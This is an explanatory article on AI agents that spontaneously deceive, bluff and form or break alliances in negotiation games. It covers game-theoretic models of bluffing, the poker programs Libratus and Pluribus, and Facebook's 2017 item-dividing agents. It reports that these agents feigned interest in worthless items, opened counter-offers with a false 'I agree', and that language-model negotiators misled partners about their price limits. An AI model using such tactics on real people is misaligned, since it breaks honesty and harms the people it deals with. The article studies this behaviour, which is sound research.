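# Spontaneous deception, bluffing and alliance formation in AI agents in negotiation games

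## What is claimed, and what deception, bluffing and alliance mean here

Negotiation is a common test for artificial intelligence because negotiating well takes language, planning and some idea of what the other side wants, and because success is easy to score. Researchers have placed AI agents, meaning programs that choose their own moves in pursuit of a goal, in many bargaining and strategy games and rewarded them only for points, profit or victory. In several of these games, the agents misled their opponents, bluffed, or made alliances and then broke them, although nobody had told them to. The same kind of program can haggle over real goods or place orders in a financial market, so it matters what causes this behaviour and how far it extends beyond games.

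In an early and often cited case from Facebook's AI laboratory, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an agent was trained to divide a small pile of books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging typed messages. Each side had its own values for the items and could not see the other's. In one dialogue with a person, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent and everything else was worth nothing. The agent began by asking for the hats and all four books. When the person refused, it gave up the books, kept the hats and scored 10 out of 10, while the person got 6. Giving up the books looked like a compromise but did not lower the agent's score. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

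Later writers have generalized from cases like this. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, argue that deception is especially likely to emerge when developers train a system to win games with a social element. They list the item-dividing agent alongside Pluribus, a poker program, and Cicero, Meta's player of the board game Diplomacy. Richter (2025) made a similar point about alliances in *Robot teamups*, a University at Buffalo news article reporting research in which agents built on language models learned to cooperate without being told to. The combined claim is that an agent rewarded only for results, among others with their own interests, will come to deceive and form alliances unprompted. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as deception and on what other causes remain once instruction is ruled out.

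### A bag of rice

In a negotiation game, players with partly opposed interests can gain by reaching an agreement. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives a very simple example. A seller could sell a kilogram of rice on the open market for $1.00, and a buyer could buy the same rice there for $2.00. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would still accept. The $1.00 difference is the surplus, which a deal divides between them. Any price between $1.00 and $2.00 leaves both better off than no deal, and a price of $1.50 splits the surplus equally, which in this game is the Nash bargaining solution.

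Normally each party knows only its own reservation price, so each is tempted to misrepresent it. If the buyer comes to think that the seller cannot go below $1.70, they will haggle between $1.70 and $2.00, and the seller will probably get most of the surplus.

There are two main ways to build an agent for such a game. One is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. In self-play, the agent practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. The other way starts with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of human writing. Developers turn it into a language model agent by giving it a role, a reservation price and the rules, and letting it choose messages and offers over several turns. It can bargain without any training in bargaining,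 though developers may also train it to earn more profit in the game.

### Deception with and without intention

In the ordinary sense of the word, deceiving requires a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Whether a program believes or intends anything is disputed, and it is impractical to delay a study of bargaining agents until philosophers settle the question.

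Park and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining deception by its effects, as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals. It must regularly behave in ways that tend to create false beliefs, and there must be a sign that this behaviour serves some other end, such as winning. Their reason is practical, since a person misled by a program is worse off whatever went on inside it. Some critics object that a language model only plays roles. Park and colleagues reply that it can then learn to play deceptive roles, which makes little difference to the person who is misled.

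Defining deception by its effects risks counting honest mistakes as deception. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, define deception by its function too, and offer three observable features that distinguish it from error: the false signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does, to the sender's advantage. Experimenters can check all three without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

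The main rival definition does require intention, in a form that suits machines. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) sets it out, drawing on *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, earlier work by Ward and others. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other holds a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not share that belief. The paper illustrates this with a small war game.

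A signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points for avoiding attack, plus 1 point for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). If the opponent attacks anyone who retreats and spares anyone who defends, a weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. The opponent then sees every signaller defend and does best not to attack, because nine in ten are strong.

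The weak signaller's bluff counts as deception because it meets all the conditions. On this account, the opponent believes the signaller is strong because it acts exactly as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked had it seen weakness. That belief is false. The signaller also intended to prevent the attack, as its choice would show if the opponent were never going to attack, whatever happened. The weak signaller would then earn 3 points by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would retreat. Its whole reason for defending was therefore to prevent the attack.

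So the rival definition is also about behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) tests for intention by whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Accidental misleading fails this test, so it doesn't count as deception. The main difference from Park and colleagues' definition is the evidence required. Game records can show a pattern of misleading effects, but establishing intention requires knowing what the agent would have done under other conditions, which usually means running it again. In the case of the worthless books, a transcript alone cannot show whether the agent asked for them because asking made the person likelier to give up the hats.

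Software agents are easy to run again, but the results may be hard to interpret when the agent is a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An experimenter who changes the conditions may therefore also change the role the model is playing.

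Researchers have not converged. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) compares the definitions of Park and of Ward and sides with observable behaviour. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives only if it misleads while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. That last condition is hard to check in open conversation and rather easier in a negotiation game, where the experimenters have handed the agent its reservation price and know what it is. (Having the number in front of it does not prove that the agent used it, of course.)

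The sharpest criticism of the effects-based approach is in Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which describes a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to say it did. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the fact. Anyone who reads only one of those transcripts will think the system is deceptive, even though nothing in it selects the concealment because it misleads. Shkolnikov grants that the definition of Park and colleagues is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain mechanisms. That seems right, though the example is a problem mainly for studies that rely on single striking transcripts. Over many runs, the system would deny trades it had made no more often than it confessed to trades it had not made, so the pattern that Park and colleagues require would be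 missing.

From here on, deception means behaviour that regularly produces false beliefs in others and benefits the agent because of those beliefs. The word implies nothing about consciousness, and any evidence that the agent intended to deceive is a separate finding.

### Several ways to mislead a buyer

Deceptive acts differ considerably in how bad they are and in how an observer could detect them. In the earlier example, the seller has a reservation price of $1.00, and the buyer has now offered $1.40.

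The seller may say, "The market would pay me $1.70." That is a lie, a statement that contradicts the speaker's own information or plan. Or the seller may say, "Last spring I sold a bag like this for $1.90." This can be true and still mislead if the price has collapsed since, which philosophers call paltering. If the buyer asks what the market pays and the seller answers, "I'd rather hear your next offer," the seller is withholding information but has not yet created a false belief.

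A bluff is a move or message that signals a stronger position than the agent has. For example, the seller might turn down the $1.40 and start packing up the rice, as if other customers were waiting, even though a sale at $1.40 is 40 cents better than the alternative. A bluff doesn't require words, but if the seller says "$1.80 is my final offer" while willing to take less, the bluff is also a lie.

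Now suppose the seller promises to hold the bag until tomorrow at $1.50, then sells it to somebody else for $1.60. The seller has broken a commitment. Whether the promise was also a lie depends on what the seller planned when making it, and much of the argument over Cicero is about what it planned when it made its promises.

An alliance is an agreement to act together against someone else, so it needs a third party. Suppose a second seller arrives with the same rice, and the two sellers agree not to go below $1.80. In most of the games below, nothing enforces such agreements, so either seller can win the customer by asking $1.75. Breaking an alliance can also do good, since competitors who act together to keep prices above the competitive level are colluding, and here the buyer is better off if one of them cheats.

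By these definitions, the agent in the 2017 dialogue didn't lie. Its request for the books made no claim about their value, and its later message that it needed the hats was true. The person made a false statement, saying that the ball would bring nothing when it was worth 2 points. People do this so routinely that some philosophers hesitate to call it lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Thomas Carson's view that when two hardened negotiators each expect the other to misstate a limit, saying "That is the highest I can go" is not a lie, because the speaker isn't guaranteeing that it is true. Under the definition used here, the remark is a lie, but it deceives only if someone believes it.

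Sorting hundreds of negotiations by hand is slow, so many researchers use a judge model, a language model that scores the honesty of other models' messages. Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed theirs the full conversation and both true reservation prices, and had it rate claims about an agent's own reservation price from 0 to 4. Outright lies score 0, misleading but technically true claims 1, withholding without lying 2 (the neutral midpoint), openness while still pursuing one's own interest 3, and helpfulness against one's own interest 4. An average near 1 can come from steady half-truths or from a mixture of lies and silence. Because the rating covers claims about price limits, it can miss a bluff made by moves alone or a promise broken later. Miceli-Barone and colleagues add that words such as "lying" and "honesty" are metaphors when applied to these systems.

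### Where uninstructed behaviour can come from

"Spontaneous" here means only that nobody instructed the agent to deceive, bluff or form alliances. The behavior could still come from at least four other sources, each with different implications for anyone deploying such an agent.

Reward alone may produce bluffing. If an agent learns a game purely by trial and error, without human examples, any bluff it makes must come from the reward and the game. This is the strongest case for calling the behaviour emergent. Even so, somebody chose the reward, and if it counts points but ignores honesty, the agent has no reason to be honest when honesty would lower its score.

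The agent may instead have copied people, since many bargaining agents learn first from records of human negotiators, which can contain feints and false limits. Lewis and colleagues argued that this was unlikely for their own agent because the people in their data were generally honest, whereas a deceptive message might earn a high reward. But there were exceptions, such as the person with the ball.

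Language models bring habits from their general training to a game even when they have been shown no example games. Their training text includes much human deceit, and *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) lists such content and badly specified objectives as likely origins of deceptive tendencies. In the rice-style negotiations of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, five models with no extra training for profit averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 on the honesty scale when they knew both prices and their opponent did not. Their instructions contained a role, a persona and the rules, but no direction to mislead. Shkolnikov would caution against calling this the models' own invention. He uses the term "emergence misattribution" for treating a deceptive strategy as the model's creation when training or the assigned role may have supplied it, and compares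 the model to a person reading from a misleading script.

Finally, the rules may make betrayal necessary to win. Diplomacy players make and break alliances as they compete for conquest, and in the war game above, a weak signaller that honestly retreats gives up a point. Deception by a strong player of such a game is evidence mostly about the game. In the rice sale, by contrast, lying may be profitable, but both sides can come out ahead at $1.50 without either lying.

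A single experiment may contain all of these sources. Researchers can separate their effects by leaving out the human examples, by testing the same model before and after training for reward, or by changing the payoffs or the assigned role while keeping the rest fixed. The discussion of each study below starts with which sources were present and which of them the researchers varied.

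## Game theory: why bluffing and short-lived alliances can pay

Researchers can study two of these sources, the reward and the rules, without building an agent. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, works out what a player who cares only about its own payoff would do. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. (The Nash bargaining solution in the rice example is a different idea from the same mathematician.) Without assuming any wish to deceive, game theory shows that in some very small games every equilibrium contains bluffing, and that in others no alliance is safe from a better offer.

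### Bluffing with the worst card

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces poker, often seen as a game of psychology, to a game small enough to solve completely, and the solution still includes bluffing.

The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players each put in one chip, the ante, and draw a card. The opener then bets one more chip or passes. After a bet, the responder can call by matching it, or fold and lose the ante. After a pass, the responder may bet, and then the opener has to call or fold. If both pass, or somebody calls, the higher card wins the chips.

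Nobody should call with the 1 or fold the 3. An opener with the 2 has no reason to bet, because the 1 will fold and the 3 will call. Kuhn found that the opener should bet the 1 with some probability *a*, anywhere from 0 to 1/3, and bet the 3 with probability 3*a*. The two cards are equally likely, so if *a* is above 0, one in four of the opener's bets is a bluff.

One in four bets should be a bluff because that ratio makes calling and folding equally good for a responder with the 2. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips if the opener has the 1 and loses 2 if the opener has the 3, for an average of 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1. If the opener bluffed more often, the responder would do better to call every time, and if the opener bluffed less often, to fold every time.

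A single bluff earns the opener nothing extra. In equilibrium, the responder calls with the 2 one time in three, so an opener who bets the 1 breaks even on average against the 2. The same bet loses 2 chips against the 3. The average loss is therefore 1 chip, the same as the opener would lose by passing. But bluffing keeps the responder calling when the opener has the 3.

If the opener always bets the 3 and never bluffs, a responder who notices will fold every 2, and the opener's bets will win only the ante. Acting first is a disadvantage, so the opener loses 1/18 of a chip per hand even with perfect play. Kuhn's payoff table implies that an opener who never bluffs loses twice as much, 1/9, against a responder who takes full advantage. A responder who never bluffs loses 1/18 per hand, instead of winning 1/18, against an opener who takes full advantage.

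The loss appears only if the opponent adapts. If the responder keeps calling one time in three, the honest opener does no worse than before. The opener can also give up bluffing without losing anything by never opening with the 3 either (*a* = 0). But that means passing with the best possible card and waiting for the responder to bet, so the opener hides strength instead of faking it. The responder has only one optimal strategy, which includes betting the 1 a third of the time after a pass.

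Bluffing also depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante. Kuhn found that if the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, the opener never bluffs, though the responder still does. If the bet is exactly twice the ante, neither bluffs, so the same selfish players would appear honest.

An equilibrium bluff may not be deception in the sense used here. A responder who knows the opener's strategy correctly believes that a bet has a one in four chance of being a bluff, even though the responder will sometimes fold the winning card. A responder who doesn't know how often the opener bluffs may be fooled regularly. The computer programs that have beaten poker professionals bluff on the same principle, at a vastly larger scale.

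### Sealed offers and lost deals

In two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses, so the players have nothing to agree about. In a negotiation, both sides can gain from an agreement, so hiding one's position can leave both worse off.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a game in which a buyer and a seller each submit one sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no deal. Each side knows only its own reservation price, which is the item's value to the buyer or its cost to the seller. In the simplest case, each reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1.

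An honest offer would equal the reservation price. Take a buyer with a value of 60 cents, facing a seller who honestly asks for cost. A bid of 60 cents catches every worthwhile deal and earns the buyer 9 cents on average. A bid of 40 cents misses the deals where the cost is between 40 and 60 cents, but it gets a better price on all the others, and the average gain goes up to 12 cents. So the buyer should shade the bid downwards. The seller has the same reason to shade the ask upwards, and each has to allow for the other's shading. There is an equilibrium in which:

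ask = 2/3 × cost + 1/4

bid = 2/3 × value + 1/12

Together, the two formulas mean that the bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25 cents. A seller with a cost of 30 cents asks for 45. A buyer with a value of 60 cents bids about 48, so they trade at about 47. But if the seller's cost is 40 cents, the ask is about 52 cents and there is no deal. They lose a surplus of 20 cents, although any price between 40 and 60 cents would have left both better off.

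Seven in sixteen worthwhile deals fail this way. These are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still collect about 84% of the surplus they would get if every worthwhile deal went through.

Shading an offer isn't lying, because an ask of 52 cents makes no claim about what the item cost. Adding "I paid 50 cents for this myself" would contradict what the seller knows. In this equilibrium the ask doesn't fool anyone either, since a buyer who knows the formula can infer the 40-cent cost from it, though only after both offers are in and it is too late to use the information. A high opening offer therefore shows only that an agent is bargaining.

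Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, in general, no bargaining rules can recover all the lost deals without also producing trades that aren't worthwhile. Their proof assumes that the buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, and that the possible valuations overlap, so neither can be sure a deal is worthwhile. It also assumes that both act in their own interest, that either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it, and that no outsider puts in money. In the example with values from $0 to $1, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 of a dollar per pair to make perfect trading possible, which is as much as the pair would gain from it on average. Without that money, no equilibrium of any other bargaining game does better than the one with the shaded offers above.

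A mediator could ask both parties in confidence for their true valuations, work out the offers they would have made in equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither party would gain by lying, because the mediator already shades their offers as they would have done themselves. In the example, the mediator would approve a trade whenever the value exceeds the cost by at least 25 cents, and would set the price at one third of the sum of the cost, the value and 50 cents. Game theorists call the general result the revelation principle, and it applies to any equilibrium of any bargaining game. A designer can therefore write rules under which selfish agents do best by telling the truth, but can't also recover the lost deals.

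The theorem assumes that an item's value to a trader doesn't depend on how much money that trader has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find cases in which efficient trade is possible. The theorem also requires the range of possible seller values to overlap with the range of possible buyer values. In the rice negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, the seller's reservation price was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have suited every pair. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent those agents from reaching a deal every time, though each still has a motive to mislead the other to get a larger share of the surplus.

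### When words carry information

In the examples so far, a bet puts chips at risk and a sealed bid commits the buyer to pay, but ordinary talk does neither. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes cheap talk as signalling in which the players care only about what happens in response to the signals, not about the signals themselves. If players can say anything without risking or committing to anything, it is reasonable to ask why anyone should listen.

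Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that a misinformed listener makes mistakes, some of which also hurt the speaker. In their example, a company called Rayco is hiring Sally, who knows her own ability, for either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can take her word. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it even with low ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

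When their interests partly align, Sally can still credibly make rough claims about her ability. Suppose her ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, she would like Rayco to think it is 0.1 higher than it is, and both sides mind an error in proportion to its square. Exact claims are useless, because Rayco would discount them and she would inflate them further. Suppose instead that she says "low" if her ability is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and that Rayco treats her as a 0.15 or a 0.65, the middle of each range. If her ability is 0.25, she would like to pass for 0.35. Saying "high" would get her treated as a 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so she tells the truth. If she wanted to exaggerate by only 0.05, she could credibly use three grades instead of two, and if she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message would be credible.

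*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved the general version. The better-informed side in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, its messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

Any seller, whatever its cost, wants the buyer to think that the market would pay $1.70. If every seller says so, the buyer learns nothing from the claim, and a buyer who has met enough sellers will stop paying attention. Such a lie works only on listeners who haven't learned to ignore it, or while enough speakers are honest to make the claim worth believing. Whether the partner can learn therefore matters in any experiment with bargaining agents. An agent that faces a fixed program, or a stream of people who each play once, may keep profiting from the same lie indefinitely. In self-play the partner is learning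 too, so the lie may stop working.

Talk can fail even when nobody has a reason to lie. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker's words have nothing to do with the facts and the listener rightly ignores them. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language. But an agent that learns to send signals by trial and error starts without a shared language, so it could well end up in this equilibrium.

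People seem to do better than the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin mention experiments in which bargainers who could talk beforehand exceeded Myerson and Satterthwaite's theoretical maximum, and they suggest that some people tell the truth even when it doesn't pay. There is also field evidence that cheap talk can convey information. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) examined millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will take less for a quick sale. Patient sellers have no reason to do the same, because they would lose more from the lower offers than they would gain from selling faster.

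Promises raise a further difficulty because the speaker can still change course after making one. Farrell and Rabin ask whether a promise is self-committing, meaning the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believes it, and whether it is self-signalling, meaning the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'll be at the restaurant on the corner" is both when two friends want to eat together.

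The offer "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine" is less reliable. Two rival firms may well have reason to keep such a bargain if they expect to go on competing and each would punish cheating by returning to full production. But either firm would want the other to believe the offer even if it planned to cheat at once, so by strict logic the offer should persuade nobody. Farrell and Rabin still doubt that it is harmless, and note that both competition law and experimental evidence support their view.

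### Any alliance can be outbid

When a game has three players, two can ally against the third. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have $300 to divide by majority vote, so any two of them can impose whatever division they like.

Ann and Ben agree to take $150 each. Cara, who is left with nothing, offers Ben $200 if he will vote with her, and would keep $100. Ben gains $50 by switching. Now Ann has nothing, so she offers Cara an even split of $150 each, which beats Cara's $100. That leaves Ben out, and he can make new offers.

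When three people divide money by majority vote, two of them would always prefer a different division. At least one person gets something in any division, and the other two can vote to take that share and split it between them, which makes both better off. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core, where the core is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by themselves.

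Ben breaks a commitment when he leaves Ann for Cara, but an observer who sees only the votes can't tell whether he ever meant to keep it. The payoffs give him the same reason to switch either way.

If the first agreement were a binding contract, the cycle would end at once, because Ann and Ben would keep their $150 each and Cara's offer would come too late. Without enforcement, foresight might help. Ben's $200 makes him the obvious target for the next round, since Ann and Cara can both do better by dividing his share. If he sees this coming, he may decide that an even split with Ann is safer. He may also care whether people will trust him next time. But these considerations depend on beliefs about how the bidding will go, or on factors outside the one-off game.

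Something similar happens in poker with more than two players. In some equilibria of a four-card, three-player version of Kuhn's game, the second player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other without reducing its own, and the rules don't determine which opponent benefits. Hughes and colleagues later formalised the difficulty of forming and keeping alliances as an "alliance dilemma" for learning agents, which is covered with the training experiments below.

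### What an equilibrium leaves open

An equilibrium describes strategies that no player would regret, given what the others are doing, but not how players arrive at them. A game can also have many equilibria. Those of the sealed-offer game differ widely in how much of the surplus they capture, according to *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, a report on eight experiments with human subjects. The subjects captured a large part of the surplus, and their behaviour broadly resembled the equilibrium with straight-line formulas. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), people played 50 rounds each, and their asks and bids agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution. So people can get close to that solution, at least with some practice and rules that limit them to a single number.

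Language models fit the theory less neatly. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now an old model, haggle over an item without knowing each other's limits. The agents reached a deal about 92% of the time, compared with a theoretical upper bound of about 74% for related games. The games aren't the same, so the result doesn't contradict the bound. Still, the agents were prompted to be strategic, aggressive and completely rational, so one might have expected more negotiations to fail.

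Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five newer models in a version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's game with up to six rounds and free messages. Theory predicts that a party who knows both reservation prices should get most of the surplus when the other party knows only its own. With all five models, the less informed party got most of it instead. When only the seller knew both prices, the buyer got between 58% and 70% of the surplus, and when only the buyer knew them, the seller got between 62% and 68%. The less informed party tended to open with an ambitious offer, and the informed party made concessions towards it.

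These informed agents were also the ones the judge model rated as misleading about their own limits. The experiment didn't compare misleading claims with openness, so the agents might have done even worse by being open. But misleading a partner and still getting the smaller share is hard to explain as a skilled pursuit of profit, so some of the explanation probably lies in the text the models learned from or the roles in their prompts.

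## Early training experiments: poker and dividing items

It is hard to tell where a language model's tactics come from. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers built simpler agents whose training they could describe completely. Each agent could play only one game, and those that used English had learned it from a few thousand short dialogues, so they negotiated far less fluently than any current language model. But their behaviour had fewer possible sources, and some were trained without any human examples, so they give clearer evidence of what reward alone can produce.

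### Poker programs that taught themselves to bluff

In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against four professionals who specialize in the game, and beat all four. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, describe it in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

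Two years later, the same researchers presented Pluribus, which plays the more common six-player game. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. The standard error was 0.025, so the size of its advantage is uncertain, but a result that good would be unlikely if it had no advantage.

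Neither program learned from human games. Pluribus began by playing at random and improved by playing against copies of itself for eight days, on a server that would have cost about $144 to rent. Libratus had a little outside help, but none of it included instructions on when to bluff. The researchers chose most of its possible bet sizes based on what earlier poker programs had commonly bet, and each night during the match it worked out better replies to the bet sizes its human opponents had used most.

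Some of Pluribus's habits also differ from those of good human players. Professionals generally consider it a mistake to call at the end of one betting round and then open the next round with a bet. Pluribus does this far more often than they do, which suggests that it did not learn its style from people.

Both programs learned by counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play in which "regret" is a running total and not a feeling. It works as follows:

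1. The program plays a hand against copies of itself, choosing its actions at random to begin with.
2. At each decision, it works out what every available action would have earned. It can do this because it knows how the copies play.
3. It compares each action's earnings with the average for its current mix of actions, and adds the difference to that action's regret.
4. The next time it faces the same decision, it favours the actions with higher regret. In the commonest version, it ignores negative regrets and chooses among the other actions in proportion to their regret.

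The regret of action *a* after *T* rounds is the sum, over all rounds *t*, of *v*ₜ(*a*) − *v*ₜ, where *v*ₜ(*a*) is what the action would have earned in round *t* and *v*ₜ is what the program's strategy earned on average. "Counterfactual" refers to how the program weights these values. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the weights depend on how likely the other players are to let a situation arise, not on how likely the program is to steer towards it. The program therefore keeps learning about decisions that its current strategy rarely reaches.

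A made-up example shows how this leads to bluffing. Suppose the pot is $100 on the last round, and the program is equally likely to hold unbeatable or worthless cards. It can bet $50 or check, which means betting nothing and having both players show their cards. Its opponent has a middling hand that beats only the worthless cards.

With worthless cards, checking earns nothing. An opponent who plays at random folds half the time, so a bet wins $100 half the time and loses $50 the other half, for an average gain of $25. A program that has been betting and checking equally often earns $12.50 on average with these cards. The regret for betting therefore rises by $12.50 and the regret for checking falls by $12.50, so the program starts betting worthless cards every time.

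The copy in the opponent's seat is learning too. While half of the bets are bluffs, calling is equally likely to win $150 or lose $50, so the copy starts to call. Once it calls more than two-thirds of the time, bluffs lose money and the program bluffs less. Calling starts to lose money once fewer than one bet in four is a bluff, so the copy folds more. The two strategies keep shifting, but their averages settle, with bluffs making up one bet in four. The proportion is the same in Kuhn's three-card game, where the bet is also half the pot.

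In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy always approaches a Nash equilibrium. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives a guaranteed limit on the remaining error that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the limit. No such guarantee exists for six players, and the case for Pluribus's strategy rests only on its winning. Hold'em is also far too large to solve decision by decision, with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points in the two-player game alone, so both programs treat similar hands and similar bet sizes as the same for much of their calculation.

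The only reward in this procedure is chips, and no part of it refers to bluffing, honesty or what the opponent believes. As in Kuhn's game, bluffs appear because opponents would otherwise learn to fold, a point Noam Brown made in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* (2019). When Pluribus refines its strategy during a hand, it works out what it would do with every hand it might be holding, balances those actions so that its bets don't give away its cards, and then takes the action for the cards it has.

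Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception*, cite a hand in which Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards and the professionals folded. (They call the game heads-up, or two-player, but it had six players.) This was certainly a bluff, and nobody had told the program to bluff. It is less clear that it was deception in the sense used here. Professionals expect bluffs, and a single hand can't show that they misjudged how often Pluribus bluffs. Pluribus also plays the same strategy against everyone, so it wasn't targeting a weakness specific to these opponents. Some of its profit also came from good cards. Facebook (2019), which helped develop the program, quotes one of its opponents, Chris Ferguson, praising how much it wins with its good hands.

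These programs also provide little evidence about alliances. In a second test, one professional at a time faced five copies of Pluribus, which could not deliberately work together because none could identify the others. Facebook points out that poker gives players little chance to communicate or collude, and that the same approach may not work in games that do.

### Learning to haggle from 5,808 dialogues

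Lewis and colleagues trained agents to divide books, hats and balls. The agents had to talk as well as act, so the researchers needed examples of people negotiating. They collected 5,808 dialogues from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, paying 15 cents per negotiation plus 5 cents for a maximum score. Each pair of workers had between five and seven items to divide. The whole pile was worth 10 points to each worker, but the two valued the items differently and could never both score 10. Both scored zero if they failed to agree or recorded different deals. They agreed in about 80% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 on average.

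In the first stage of training, a neural network learned to imitate human negotiators. Given one person's side of each dialogue and how much that person valued each item, it learned to predict the next word and the final division. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. When it negotiated with itself, 76% of its messages were copied word for word from the human dialogues.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The agent held 4,086 practice negotiations with a fixed copy of the imitation model. Training made the words the agent had used more likely if it scored above its recent average and less likely if it scored below. The researchers kept the partner fixed because the messages drifted away from human language when both sides learned. They also gave the agent one round of imitation training for every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

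The researchers then added planning. Before sending a message, the agent drafted 10 candidates and simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, writing both sides itself. It sent the candidate with the best average result, so each message could take 50 simulations. Agents could plan this way with or without the reward training.

The researchers tested four versions on people, using new sets of items and values. They told the people that their partners were human, and few seem to have realised otherwise. (That false belief was the researchers' doing, not the agents'.)

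| Version | Average score, agent vs person (no deal = 0) | Average score when they agreed, agent vs person | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 6.2 vs 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and reward training | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 6.4 vs 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 7.1 vs 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Imitation, reward training and planning | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 8.0 vs 7.1 | 57.2% |

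Only the version with both reward training and planning outscored its human partners. Yet it averaged slightly less than the version that only imitated people, because so many of its negotiations failed. It did much better against the imitation model, outscoring it 8.3 to 4.2 and reaching a deal 94% of the time.

Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's bargaining style. The agent often repeated the same demand in new words, which worked better on the simulated partner it had trained against than on people, many of whom preferred to walk away with nothing.

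The agent also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way tend to come at the end, and the other person rarely keeps haggling. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had therefore learned to predict that these words would help its offer succeed. It seems to have signaled agreement falsely because of the expected effect on its partner.

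### Did the agents learn to deceive?

Lewis and colleagues based their claim of deception on a different tactic, which was to show interest in a worthless item and later "compromise" by giving it up. They printed one example, the dialogue about the four books mentioned at the start. The items had these values:

| Item | Value to the agent | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 4 books | 0 | 1 |
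| Each of 2 hats | 5 | 2 |
| The ball | 0 | 2 |

The agent first asked for everything but the ball, which would have left the person with 2 points. Its second offer, to take just the hats, led to the 10-to-6 result.

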